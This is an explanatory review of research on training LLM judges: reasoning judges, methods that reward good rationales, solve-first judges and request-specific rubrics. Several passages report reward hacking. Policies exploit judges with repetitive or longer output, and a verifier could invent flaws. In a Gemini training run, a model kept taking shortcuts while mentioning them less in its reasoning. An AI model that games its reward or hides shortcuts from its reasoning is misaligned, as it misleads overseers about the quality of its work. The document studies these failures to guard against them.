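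One reasoning judge became less useful for training a policy as it became more accurate. Raychev and colleagues saved copies of the judge during its own training, and the copy with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later copy with 82.3%.

This contradicts the Meta and Yale results less directly than it seems to. The reasoning judges here were trained with GRPO alone, which also failed in the Meta and Yale work, while the answer-only judges learned by imitation, so the two groups differ in training method as well as in reasoning. The reference judge was itself an answer-only model, and may have favoured policies trained by judges like itself. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different, larger Qwen3 model to compare the best stories from two of the settings, it preferred the answer-only side in 42 of 80 cases, or about half.

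High scores hid a lack of variety here too. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best policy trained against the answer-only judge opened with the same line. A judge that sees only two stories at a time cannot penalize repetition across the whole set.

### Benchmark accuracy as a guide

The studies by Lai and by Liu and their colleagues both found judges with nearly equal accuracy whose policies turned out very differently. In the Meta and Yale study, the 14-billion-parameter judge agreed with the reference judge more often than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did, yet the policies trained against the larger judge were the ones whose scores from the reference judge collapsed. A benchmark tests a judge on existing answers, but during training the policy keeps producing new ones and moves towards those the judge overrates.

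Accuracy also counts every mistake equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out that some wrong rankings barely harm the policy being trained, and a few help it. Versions of accuracy that weight errors by their harm usually predicted the resulting policy's performance better, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

A judge's accuracy still matters. In the Meta and Yale study, an untrained Qwen3-4B judge agreed with the reference judge much less than the trained judges did, and training against it produced only small improvements. Larger non-reasoning judges delayed the collapse. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduced that benchmark, calls accuracy a prerequisite for good training but not a sufficient one, and recommends its scores more readily for picking the best of several finished answers than for training. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that a reward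 model's vulnerability to hacking mattered more than its score on the original RewardBench. Training against a 7-billion-parameter reward model mostly made the answers longer, while their length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

The evidence from Lai and colleagues suggests that the fidelity score is a better guide, but no one has tested it on judges like those in the Meta and Yale study. It also measures a judge's reasons on ordinary answers, whereas the reference judge's reasoning failed on answers from a policy that had adapted to its judge over hundreds of training steps. A developer can test for this failure only by running some of the training and then having people read what the policy writes. In the Meta and Yale study, the training judge, the reference judge and a public benchmark all scored the Llama policy highly, and the researchers found the problem by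 reading its replies.

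## Does rewarding good reasons produce better judges?

A judge rewarded only for its verdicts can get full reward even if its reasons are poor, so an obvious remedy is to reward good reasons too. Four methods published in 2026 do this, but only when the verdict is correct. They differ in how they identify good reasons and in how much they reward a correct verdict that lacks them.

### Multiplying the verdict by the reasons

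In the MetaJudge study, Wang and colleagues had the judge list its reasons in order of importance, and matched them one to one with the reasons that human experts gave. The reward is

reward = average precision × (1 if the verdict is correct, otherwise 0)

Average precision is a measure from search engines. At each reason that matches an expert's, it takes the share of the list so far that has matched. It then adds up these shares and divides by the number of expert reasons. Suppose the experts gave four reasons, and the judge lists five, three of which match. If the matches are in places 1, 2 and 4, the shares are 1, 1 and 0.75, and the average precision is 2.75 / 4 = 0.69. If they are in places 3, 4 and 5, the shares are 0.33, 0.5 and 0.6, and the average precision is 0.36. The formula therefore rewards a judge for putting the matching reasons first. It doesn't penalize useless reasons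 at the end of the list, and the team didn't limit the list's length during training.

R-Align uses a simpler rule. A judgment earns 1 if the verdict is correct and a meta-judge classifies the rationale as including the deciding factors in a reference rationale, and 0 otherwise. Lai and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro as the meta-judge for their benchmark, but it would have cost too much to query throughout training, so they used the open model GPT-OSS-120B there instead. Its decisions agreed with Gemini's at an F1 of 0.84 to 0.91, depending on the dataset.

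### Adding a bonus to the verdict

RM-NLHF, from the other group of Wang and colleagues, rewards a correct verdict whatever the reasons and adds a bonus if the critique resembles a human one:

- −1 for output in the wrong format
- 0 for a wrong verdict
- 1 for a correct verdict with a failed critique
- 1 + λ for a correct verdict with a critique that passes (an F1 above 0.5)

The constant λ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bonus.

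The recipe example, in which the peanuts in the noodles (B) should decide for the soup (A), shows how a bonus differs from a strict requirement. The table gives the advantage of each judgment under GRPO, with λ set to 1. (R-Align in fact used PPO, but GRPO makes the rewards easier to compare.)

| Reason given | Verdict | Verdict only | R-Align's rule | RM-NLHF's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B takes fifty minutes (false) | A | +0.58 | −0.58 | 0 |
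| Only A gives every quantity | A | +0.58 | −0.58 | 0 |
| B contains peanuts | A | +0.58 | +1.73 | +1.41 |
| B has clearer steps | B | −1.73 | −0.58 | −1.41 |

Both rules single out the peanut rationale. But if no judgment in the group mentioned peanuts, R-Align's strict rule would give all of them 0, and the judge would learn nothing from that labeled pair. RM-NLHF's bonus rule would fall back on the verdicts, so it would again reward a lucky guess and reinforce the false claim about fifty minutes.

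Most preference pairs come without a human critique to compare with. For these, RM-NLHF trains a second, scalar model called MetaRM, which predicts the reward from the request, both answers and the judge's critique. When the verdict is correct, MetaRM's prediction can add a bonus but can't lower the reward below 1. For example, a prediction of 1.6 gives a reward of 1.6, but a prediction of 0.7 still gives a reward of 1.

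Because the judge's critiques change as it trains, a MetaRM trained only at the start gradually becomes less accurate. The team therefore updates MetaRM at every training step on the pairs that have human critiques, then uses it to score the rest.

### EnGRICH: key points and guided retries

In October 2026 Li and colleagues published EnGRICH, which keeps more detail from the human critiques. One model, the rubric generator, reads a request and its two answers and writes one to five key points that a good critique should cover. Another, the verifier, labels each point as matched, missing or incorrect, depending on whether the judge's critique covers it correctly, omits or only partly covers it, or contradicts it. With m matched, u missing and e incorrect points,

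score = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

Suppose there are five key points about the recipes, including that the noodles take twenty minutes to cook. A critique covers three points correctly, omits one, and gives the noodles' cooking time as fifty minutes. Its score is 6 / (6 + 1 + 2) = 0.67. If it had not mentioned the cooking time at all, it would have scored 6 / (6 + 2) = 0.75, so an error lowers the score more than an omission does. A false claim about anything other than the five points does not affect the score.

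As in RM-NLHF, a correct verdict earns 1 plus λ times the score, and a wrong one earns 0. EnGRICH also handles pairs on which all eight sampled judgments are wrong, which would normally teach the judge nothing. It picks one of the eight at random, shows the judge the critique from that judgment with the labelled key points, and asks for a new critique and verdict. The prompt doesn't reveal the preferred answer or say that the old verdict was wrong.

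If the new verdict is correct, the revised judgment replaces the original. Suppose it earns a reward of 1.5 and the other seven judgments in the group earn 0. EnGRICH subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the revised judgment gets an advantage of +1.31 and the others get −0.19 each. Training then treats the revision as if the judge had written it without help, so that the judge learns to find those points on its own.

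This resembles the hints in STaR, where the model is told the winner and has to explain why it won. In EnGRICH, the judge is told only the reasons, although a list made up mostly of one answer's faults is a strong clue to the winner. EnGRICH checks only the verdict of a revision, so a judge could pass by just switching its choice. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, and they don't claim that a guided retry succeeds more often than an extra unguided attempt.

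### What the judges gained

Three of the teams compared their judge with one trained on the same pairs but rewarded only for its verdicts. RM-NLHF's figure is an average over seven benchmarks.

| Judge | Test of verdicts | Rewarded for verdicts only | Rewarded for reasons too |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaJudge, 14B | RM-Bench | 83.6% | 86.7% |
| MetaJudge, 14B | JudgeBench | 70.0% | 79.1% |
| MetaJudge, 30B | RM-Bench | 84.9% | 87.1% |
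| MetaJudge, 30B | JudgeBench | 75.7% | 82.0% |
| R-Align, 8B | HelpSteer3 | 72.9% | 73.1% |
| R-Align, 8B | RewardBench 2 | 89.2% | 89.8% |
| R-Align, 14B | HelpSteer3 | 75.5% | 76.3% |
| R-Align, 14B | RewardBench 2 | 88.1% | 92.0% |
| RM-NLHF, 7B | Seven benchmarks | 61.6% | 63.4% |

The largest gains are on JudgeBench, where the 14-billion-parameter MetaJudge model improved from 55.8% to 66.9% on knowledge questions and from 78.6% to 91.1% in mathematics. The 30-billion-parameter model did not improve in mathematics but rose from 76.2% to 95.2% in code, a gain of eight pairs out of 42. It is encouraging that judges trained on comments about HelpSteer3 answers also improved on a benchmark whose labels depend on correctness rather than taste.

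The published average for the RM-NLHF judge is 64.8%, but it covers only six of the seven benchmarks, while the figures beside it cover all seven. The average over all seven is 63.4%, which cuts the gain from 3.2 points to 1.9. The correction also weakens the team's claim that giving the bonus even for wrong verdicts lowers the average substantially. The average in that case was 62.8%, so the decrease is 0.6 points, not the two points implied by the published average.

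The reasons improved more than the verdicts did. In the MetaJudge study, rationale consistency on HelpSteer3 rose from 0.251 before training to 0.372, or about 1.6 expert reasons per pair. One-sided praise, which was common in the outcome-only judge's reasons, fell to 0.05%, and the share of reasons that cited concrete evidence reached 98.7%. On creative writing, however, consistency rose only from 0.239 to 0.253, so the new reward mostly prevented the decline that came with outcome-only training.

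R-Align's effect on the reasons was large in both models:

| Model and benchmark | Spurious correctness, verdicts only | Spurious correctness, R-Align |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, HelpSteer3 | 44.6% | 34.6% |
| 8B, RewardBench 2 | 25.9% | 21.7% |
| 8B, PPE-Preference | 47.4% | 34.9% |
| 14B, HelpSteer3 | 46.9% | 29.2% |
| 14B, RewardBench 2 | 29.0% | 14.6% |
| 14B, PPE-Preference | 45.7% | 26.9% |

Because Gemini 3 Pro wrote references for both training and testing, some of the improvement may consist of learning what Gemini tends to mention.

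EnGRICH's results show how much such figures depend on the measure. Li and colleagues found that 17.1% of their 12-billion-parameter judge's correct verdicts had flawed critiques by RM-NLHF's standard, compared with 25.8% when they removed the score for key points. But when they compared the critiques with human ones using a measure from the MetaJudge study, the average F1 was only 0.194. With an average that low, at most 39% of the critiques could score above 0.5, although about 83% do so by RM-NLHF's standard.

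### What the policies gained

Each team also trained policies against its judge and against an outcome-only judge:

| Judge | Test of the policy | Outcome-only judge | Judge rewarded for reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaJudge, 30B | Arena-Hard, creative writing | 62.0% | 69.1% |
| MetaJudge, 30B | Arena-Hard, hard requests | 19.1% | 21.2% |
| R-Align, 8B | Average of eight benchmarks | 57.6 | 59.7 |
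| R-Align, 14B | Average of eight benchmarks | 59.4 | 61.7 |
| EnGRICH, 12B | IFEval | 83.7% | 87.1% |
| EnGRICH, 12B | AlpacaEval 2 | 40.5% | 42.8% |
| EnGRICH, 12B | Arena-Hard, creative writing | 19.2% | 21.4% |

In the MetaJudge study, the confidence intervals are well apart for creative writing but overlap for hard requests. Wang and colleagues suggest that creative prompts often contain requirements that a careless judge misses, such as a word limit or an element the story must include.

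R-Align's averages combine gains and losses across eight benchmarks. With the 14-billion-parameter judge, the policy scored higher than its outcome-only counterpart on six benchmarks, tied on one and scored slightly lower on a coding test. With the 8-billion-parameter judge, it also scored higher on six, but about three points lower on tests of precise instructions and long conversations. Compared with using an untrained judge, training the judge on verdicts alone raised the policy's average only from 59.1 to 59.4 for Qwen3-14B, and lowered it from 58.1 to 57.6 for the 8-billion-parameter judge.

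RM-NLHF compared its two policies directly on Arena-Hard. The policy trained with the bonus won 52.3% of comparisons and lost 39.4%, and its answers were shorter. Its margin was 23 points with Gemini 3 Pro as the examiner, but less than six with Qwen3-Max or Kimi K2.5.

Language models also graded the other Arena-Hard results. In the Meta and Yale study, a policy scored very highly on this benchmark without doing what users asked, so these gains need support from tests that no model grades. One such test is IFEval, in which a program checks whether the answer follows instructions such as a minimum length. The EnGRICH policy satisfied 18 more of IFEval's 541 prompts than the policy trained by the outcome-only judge. Training with R-Align's 14-billion-parameter judge also led to higher scores on tests with an answer key, by 2.4 points on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination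 and 3.2 points on graduate-level science. However, none of the four teams trained a policy for nearly as long as the Meta and Yale researchers did. RM-NLHF and EnGRICH used 100 steps, while the worst exploitation in the Meta and Yale study appeared after several hundred.

### Testing the earlier methods again

To compare EnGRICH with its predecessors, Li and colleagues retrained the MetaJudge and RM-NLHF methods on two new base models and tested them on seven benchmarks:

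| Training method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Verdicts only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| MetaJudge's reward | 65.9% | 66.6% |
| RM-NLHF | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |

On average, the two earlier methods did no better than outcome-only training for Gemma, and hardly better for Qwen. The policies trained with these judges showed the same pattern. On creative writing, the policy trained with the outcome-only Gemma judge scored 19.2%, compared with 18.9% for MetaJudge's reward and 19.7% for RM-NLHF.

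The comparison is unfair to MetaJudge's reward. Because that reward needs human reasons for every pair, its judge trained only on the 12,000 pairs that had them, while the others trained on all 60,000. Coming within a point of outcome-only training with a fifth of the data is a respectable result. The study has no outcome-only judge trained on the same 12,000 pairs for comparison.

RM-NLHF used the full set, so its result is harder to dismiss. In its own team's tests, the bonus added 1.9 points for a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. Li and colleagues used judges that wrote short critiques without long reasoning, and they trained only small add-on layers instead of the whole model. They also had more reason to tune their own method than its rivals. Even so, a reward for good reasons doesn't seem to guarantee better verdicts, and no other group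 has yet tested EnGRICH's lead of about three points in the same way.

### Invented flaws in mathematical proofs

Mathematics provides a test in which a meta-judge doesn't need a human critique, because it can check whether an alleged flaw exists. In Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, the judge is a verifier that reads a proof, lists its problems and gives a score of 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, or 0 for a fatally flawed one. Mathematicians scored a set of proofs, and the verifier's first reward depended on how close its score came to theirs:

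score reward = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

A verifier could earn the full reward by scoring a bad proof 0 and describing an error that wasn't there. To prevent this, mathematicians also graded a sample of the verifier's analyses, and Shao and colleagues used the grades to train a meta-verifier. The meta-verifier checks whether the listed problems are real and whether they justify the score, then grades the analysis 0, 0.5 or 1. The new reward multiplies the format check, the score reward and this grade, so a correct score supported only by an invented flaw can earn nothing.

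The average grade of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. The meta-verifier assigned these grades, so the average would also have risen if the verifier had merely learned how to get higher grades without giving better reasons. If the improvement is real, rewarding good reasons made the reasons more trustworthy without making the verdicts more accurate.

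The verifier then served as a GenRM for training a model to write proofs. That model also had to assess its own proof, and its reward was

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × score reward × grade of the self-assessment

provided that the format was right. A model that writes a worthless proof and calls it perfect earns 0. If it admits that the proof fails and correctly explains why, it earns 0.24, and a perfect proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1. The finished system solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and mathematicians checked the proofs. This shows that a policy can train against such a verifier and still produce valid work, but the experiments include no policy trained against a verifier without the meta-verifier, so the contribution of the rewarded reasons remains unknown.

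### Could the reasons only look better?

Rewarding a judge's rationale trains the text the judge writes, but may not change how it picks an answer. A judge might keep choosing the longer answer while learning to write the kind of reasons that human experts give. Its rationale would then be better grounded but less faithful to how it made the choice, and every measure of agreement with human reasons would improve.

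Judges can learn to write reasons that their verdicts don't follow. MetaJudge found that when only the reasons were rewarded, the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted them, because the reward didn't depend on the verdict. It therefore multiplies the reward for reasons by the correctness of the verdict. RM-NLHF found that in long training runs the judge repeated identical critiques, which raised its reward for critiques while its reward for verdicts fell. In response, RM-NLHF instructed the model that compares the critiques to check for repetition first.

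In October 2026, Google reported a related problem in a policy rather than a judge. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model kept taking shortcuts but mentioned them less often, and the share it left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26% over the same period, according to a passage from the company's safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). That would mean unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty didn't apply to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about constant.

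In this run, Google penalized the model for an admission, whereas the four methods reward a judge for finding what human reviewers found. A judge can't do that without reading the answers closely, and once it has written that the noodles contain peanuts, those words are in its context when it produces the verdict. But all four methods also discourage admissions to some extent. "I prefer A because it is longer" will rarely match an expert's reason, so a judge swayed by length earns more reward by giving a different one.

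The best evidence that rewarding good reasons changes more than a judge's wording comes from the policies trained with these judges. Policy training uses only the verdicts, so a judge that gave the same verdicts with better-worded reasons would produce the same policy. R-Align's 8-billion-parameter judge was within 0.6 points of its outcome-only counterpart's accuracy on all three benchmarks, yet the policy trained with it averaged 2.1 points higher. Unless that gap is just variation between training runs, the judges' verdicts on the policies' new answers must have differed in ways the benchmarks didn't measure.

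Wang and colleagues also tested whether the critiques in RM-NLHF help improve answers. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro revise answers, changing only what the judge's critique called for. Gemini solved 82.3% of the programming problems in HumanEval+ with critiques from the outcome-only judge and 87.2% with critiques from the RM-NLHF judge. On MATH-500, it solved 67.0% and 68.4%, respectively. Programs and answer keys determine these scores, so the RM-NLHF judge's critiques did identify more real faults.

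Neither result shows that the judge's stated reasons determined its verdicts. None of the four teams tested this, for example by removing a cited flaw and checking whether the verdict changed.

### The cost of human critiques

MetaJudge's main limitation, according to its paper, is that it relies on human reasons. The paper argues that collecting them adds little work when a developer is already collecting new preferences, because annotators who must give reasons also choose more carefully. But that doesn't help with the many existing datasets that contain only labels.

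R-Align fills the gap with rationales that Gemini 3 Pro writes after being given the preference, so its judges depend on how well Gemini explains that preference. RM-NLHF and EnGRICH instead learn from a small number of human critiques how to assess the rest, and both found this easy to get wrong. When the RM-NLHF team rewarded critiques where human ones existed and only verdicts elsewhere, the judge did worse than one trained on verdicts throughout. When Li and colleagues limited EnGRICH's key-point rewards and retries to the pairs with human critiques, the Gemma judge averaged 67.4%, the same as with outcome-only training.

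The rubric generator, which stands in for the human critics, also has to keep learning. When Li and colleagues stopped updating it after its initial training, the average fell from 70.3% to 66.7%. Removing the guided retries or the score for key points lowered the average less, to 69.3% and 68.2% respectively. But on pairs without a human critique, the label is the only training signal. The generator gets a higher reward when its key points give higher scores to critiques with correct verdicts than to critiques with wrong ones. It could therefore learn to list whatever tends to accompany a correct verdict, which is the weakness these methods were meant to remove. The main safeguard is continued training on the pairs that have human critiques.

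Rewarding good reasons adds a modest amount of computation to training. In RM-NLHF, comparing critiques and updating MetaRM lengthened each training step from 156 to 196 seconds for the 7-billion-parameter judge and from 655 to 766 seconds for the 32-billion-parameter one. The extra models are needed only during training, so a finished judge takes about as much compute to run as any other GenRM.

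Human critiques remain the scarce part of the training data. Li and colleagues trained versions of EnGRICH on the same 60,000 pairs, with human critiques for 0, 3,000, 6,000 or 12,000 of them. Both the verdicts and the critiques improved with each increase, so even a method designed to need few human critiques was still benefiting from more.

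## Does it help to make the judge do the task or set criteria first?

Human critiques are scarce, so some developers change what the judge has to write before its verdict rather than reward its reasons. They may have it first do the user's task itself, or work from criteria written for that request. They can train such judges with labelled pairs and, for some tasks, an answer key.

An invented request helps to compare these methods. A user wants an advertisement of at most 100 characters for a budgeting app called Pennyjar, and the advertisement must name the app. There are two answers:

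- A: "Save more, stress less. Pennyjar tracks every coin for you."
- B: "Take charge of your money today with the smartest and friendliest budgeting app you will ever download!"

A has 59 characters, while B has 103 and never names the app. A judge that goes by energy and warmth could easily prefer B, and one that chose A for its snappy opening would reach the correct verdict for the wrong reason.

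### Judges that fail on problems they can solve

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *S2J*, had 12 models answer questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge, and also judge pairs of answers to the same questions. They then measured how often a model misjudged a question it could answer:

gap = P(wrong verdict, given that the judge's own answer is right)

The gap ranged from 13.9% for a 32-billion-parameter RM-R1 to 37.3% for Qwen2.5-7B, a general chat model. Flipping a coin would give 50%.

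In one problem, the point (4, 7) is on the graph of y = 3f(2x) + 1, and the task is to find the sum of the coordinates of a point that must be on y = f(x). Substituting gives f(8) = 2, so the point is (8, 2) and the sum is 10. Qwen2.5-7B reached this answer when it solved the problem. As a judge, it preferred a solution that answered 4, and wrote that the other solution had derived (8, 2) incorrectly.

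Lucky guesses inflate some of these figures. The graduate-level science questions have four options, and Qwen2.5-7B answered only 32.0% of them correctly. If it guessed whenever it didn't know, about seven in ten of its right answers were lucky, so it is not surprising that it misjudged 44.5% of those questions. But guessing rarely works on the mathematics problems, and the model still misjudged 33.7% of the ones it had solved.

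When Sun and colleagues put the correct answer in the prompt, accuracy rose to 93–97% for the 32-billion-parameter judges and 83–92% for the 7-billion-parameter ones. Their method, Solve-to-Judge (S2J), therefore makes the judge solve the problem itself first, then evaluate both answers against its solution and give a verdict. The judge earns a reward of 0.5 for a correct solution and another 0.5 for a correct verdict. For questions with an answer key, a program checks the solution.

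A request such as the Pennyjar advertisement has no answer key, so a scalar reward model scores the judge's own attempt and the two candidates. The attempt earns 0.5 if its score is above the midpoint of the candidates' scores. If the candidates score 4 and 1, the attempt needs more than 2.5. When the scalar model ranks the two candidates wrongly, only the verdict earns a reward.

Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 pairs and varied the reward:

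| Reward | Accuracy, objective questions | Accuracy, human preferences | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 56.7% | 60.4% | 37.3% |
| Solution only | 53.4% | 52.5% | 44.5% |
| Verdict only | 62.5% | 62.7% | 30.4% |
| Both | 65.5% | 64.3% | 21.1% |

Across four benchmarks, average accuracy rose from 66.9% to 72.7%. The 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 scored 71.3% after training on more than three times as many pairs.

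Rewarding the solution alone made the judge worse, so practice at solving problems doesn't automatically improve judging. S2J adds its two rewards, whereas MetaJudge multiplies them, so in S2J a correct solution followed by a wrong verdict that ignores it still earns 0.5, as much as a lucky verdict after a wrong solution. The smaller gap suggests that the trained judge uses its solutions more, but the reward doesn't require it to.

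For Pennyjar, an S2J judge would write its own advertisement. To do this well, it would have to take account of the character limit and the app's name, so it would be more likely to notice that B leaves the name out. But no step makes it count B's characters. Its own advertisement earns a reward for a high score from a scalar model, which doesn't count characters either.

### When the judge's own answer is wrong

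*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar idea without any training. Eleven general models answered questions, and each then judged other models' answers with its own answer in the prompt as a reference. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, this raised the judges' F1 scores from 0.46–0.75 to 0.78–0.97 when the judge was right and the other model was wrong.

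The ordinary prompt had already told the judge to solve the question step by step before judging, so that instruction alone was not enough. Writing the reference before seeing any other answer may have helped. An S2J judge has both candidates in its context while it writes its solution, so it could repeat a persuasive mistake from one of them.

When the judge's own answer was wrong, using it as a reference made the judgments worse, because the judge could mark down a correct answer for disagreeing with its own. On MMLU-Pro, the method helped only judges that could answer more than about half the questions themselves. Lin and colleagues expect that threshold to differ between tests.

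*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and found that judges tended to disregard them in favour of their own prior knowledge. When a judge writes the wrong reference itself, there is no such conflict between the reference and its prior knowledge to signal the error.

Many requests also have no single right answer. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), language models looked for errors in news summaries. When the judge was shown the original article, a larger share of its complaints pointed to real errors. Adding a correct reference summary while still showing the article removed 82% of that gain, although a reference helped on questions with one right answer. A likely reason is that the judge treated harmless differences from the reference as errors. Similarly, if the judge's own advertisement for Pennyjar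 mentions that the app is free, the judge may fault A for leaving that out.

### Criteria written for the request

Many judges, including the one in *Reward Reasoning Model*, apply a fixed list of criteria, such as accuracy and level of detail, to every request. A judge using such a list might favour B for its enthusiasm, and the list wouldn't include the 100-character requirement. A rubric written for the request turns the user's requirements into items to check.

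DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1 write their own criteria, but they do so with access to both answers. The key points that Li and colleagues use in EnGRICH even name specific faults in the two answers. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) present Rubric-ARM, a system with a separately trained rubric writer that is given only the request, so an attractive answer can't influence the criteria.

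Its rubrics contain hard rules, taken from the user's explicit requirements, and principles, which are general qualities such as a clear structure. For Pennyjar, the hard rules would be that the advertisement has at most 100 characters and names the app. The judge first picks a "gatekeeper criterion", the most important rule it can check objectively, such as a word limit. It then writes a justification for each answer under every rubric item, so it has to comment on B's length and the missing name before it reaches a verdict.

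The rubric writer and the judge both start from Qwen3-8B and learn the format by imitating synthetic examples. Reinforcement learning then alternates between them:

1. The rubric writer stays fixed and supplies one rubric per pair. The judge trains with GRPO, and earns rewards for a correct verdict and for addressing every item.
2. The judge stays fixed and the rubric writer trains. A rubric earns 1 if the judge picks the preferred answer when using it, and 0 otherwise.

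The judge is trained before the rubric writer because an unreliable judge makes the rubric writer's reward noisy. If a rubric leads to the right verdict with probability p, the variance of its reward is p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5, when the verdict is no better than chance. When Xu and colleagues trained the rubric writer first, average accuracy on ten tests fell from 74.8% to 72.4%.

The untrained Qwen3-8B scored 58.9% in both roles. Rubric-RM, a predecessor from *OpenRubrics* (2025) that learned only by imitation, scored 70.1%, and the two 32-billion-parameter versions of RM-R1 scored 73.3% and 74.0%. Rubric-ARM took 33.5 seconds on 100 prompts, compared with 260 seconds for a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1, because it replaces long reasoning with a short rubric and a brief check.

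A policy satisfied 72.5% of the prompts in IFEval before training, 73.6% after training against RM-R1, and 76.2% after training against Rubric-ARM. But in the Meta and Yale study, rubrics didn't stop policies from exploiting judges that gave no reasons.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the rubric, because none of them includes the same judge trained without one. The rubric writer is also rewarded only for the verdict, so lucky guesses can reinforce bad criteria as well as bad reasons.

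Even a good rubric doesn't guarantee a careful check. In one case, a user wanted exactly two paragraphs about Nextcloud, a file-storage platform, with the keywords "cloud storage" and "open-source". Rubric-RM and Rubric-ARM both listed these requirements as hard rules. Rubric-RM's judge wrongly wrote that the better answer had three paragraphs and rejected it. Rubric-ARM's judge counted two and noticed that the other answer lacked "open-source". A short program would count reliably, but Rubric-ARM's judge has to count in text.

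### Rubrics that leave out the deciding point

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, warns that a rubric that misses an important requirement can mislead the verdict even when the feedback is fluent. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, measured how often this happens. They selected 1,147 difficult pairs, including many where the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. Experts wrote yes-or-no criteria for each request without seeing the answers. Language models then judged the pairs without a rubric, with a rubric of their own, and with the experts' rubric:

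| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Experts' rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Writing a rubric helped every judge, but the experts' rubrics helped much more. The five methods the study tested for generating rubrics recovered only 26–54% of the experts' criteria, and most of the criteria they produced matched none of the experts'. Sampling more rubrics didn't close the gap; GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with four rubrics and 46.8% with 32.

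In one case, a user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" and gave no interest rate. The experts' rubric required the answer to ask for the rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic instead, which is sensible in general, but here it led the judge to wrongly prefer an answer that assumed a 3% rate over one that asked for it.

Accuracy on ordinary requests should be higher, because the pairs were chosen to defeat shallow judges. The study tested prompted models, not Rubric-ARM's trained writer. Its results are most informative about requirements that users leave unstated, whereas Pennyjar's limit and name are both explicit. A rubric writer would be more likely to miss an unstated requirement, such as that an advertisement for a savings app shouldn't promise returns it can't guarantee.

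Judges still made some errors even with the experts' rubrics. One judge wrote that an answer failed the requirement for complete, directly usable code, then chose it anyway for its better explanation. Zhang and colleagues found that judges often traded off binding requirements against other qualities, so a judge could name the deciding requirement in its rationale and still not base its verdict on it.

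### Many criteria or one thorough check

A longer list of criteria leaves fewer gaps, but it may also leave the judge less room to check any one of them properly. A team from the same institutions studied this trade-off with a judge called Mix-GRM. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Length Scaling*, split ordinary rationales into units, each with a principle, a judgment on it and a partial verdict. They then rebuilt the units in two styles:

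- For breadth, they merged the units from several rationales and removed duplicates and the rarest principles.
- For depth, a model first solved the task. They kept at most three principles and rewrote the judgments in the light of that solution.

The team trained Qwen3-8B on about 9,000 examples by imitation and 21,000 by GRPO, with a reward only for the verdict. The mixed judge learned from broad rationales on questions of preference and deep ones on questions of correctness. Rationales in the two styles had broadly similar lengths, so differences in computing cost can't explain much of the result:

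| Training rationales | Preference, after imitation | Correctness, after imitation | Preference, after GRPO | Correctness, after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.2% | 72.2% | 68.9% | 76.4% |
| Breadth | 69.3% | 70.2% | 71.0% | 71.5% |
| Depth | 65.9% | 72.8% | 71.0% | 77.7% |
| Mixed | 70.0% | 73.5% | 72.6% | 78.7% |

After imitation training, breadth improved judgments of preference but worsened judgments of correctness, while depth did the reverse. But after GRPO, the deep judge matched the broad one on preference and beat it by 6.2 points on correctness. The paper concludes that each style suits a different kind of task, but a developer who had to choose one would do better with depth.

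Two of the paper's examples show how each style can fail. When a user asked in Japanese whether Afghanistan was a puppet of Pakistan, the broad judge chose the answer written in Japanese, while the deep judge focused on the history and chose a detailed answer in English. On a chemistry question about which reaction was most likely, the broad judge chose a wrong answer because it covered every option, while the deep judge worked out the reaction and chose the correct answer.

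The mixed judge used the style that fitted the task 73% of the time after imitation training and 95% after GRPO, although the reward never depended on style. Outcome-only training can therefore teach a judge how to approach a request, even though it made the reasons less specific in the MetaJudge study. Zhang and colleagues identified the styles from signs such as the number of principles and certain stock phrases, which don't show whether the reasons were sound.

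The Pennyjar request belongs partly to each category. As creative writing, it would probably get the broad style, with principles for length, the app's name, tone and persuasiveness, which should expose the missing name. Finding that B has 103 characters takes the deep style's step-by-step work. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that many real requests combine the two, and that a judge trained to commit to one style may handle such requests less flexibly. They leave a benchmark for these mixed requests to future work.
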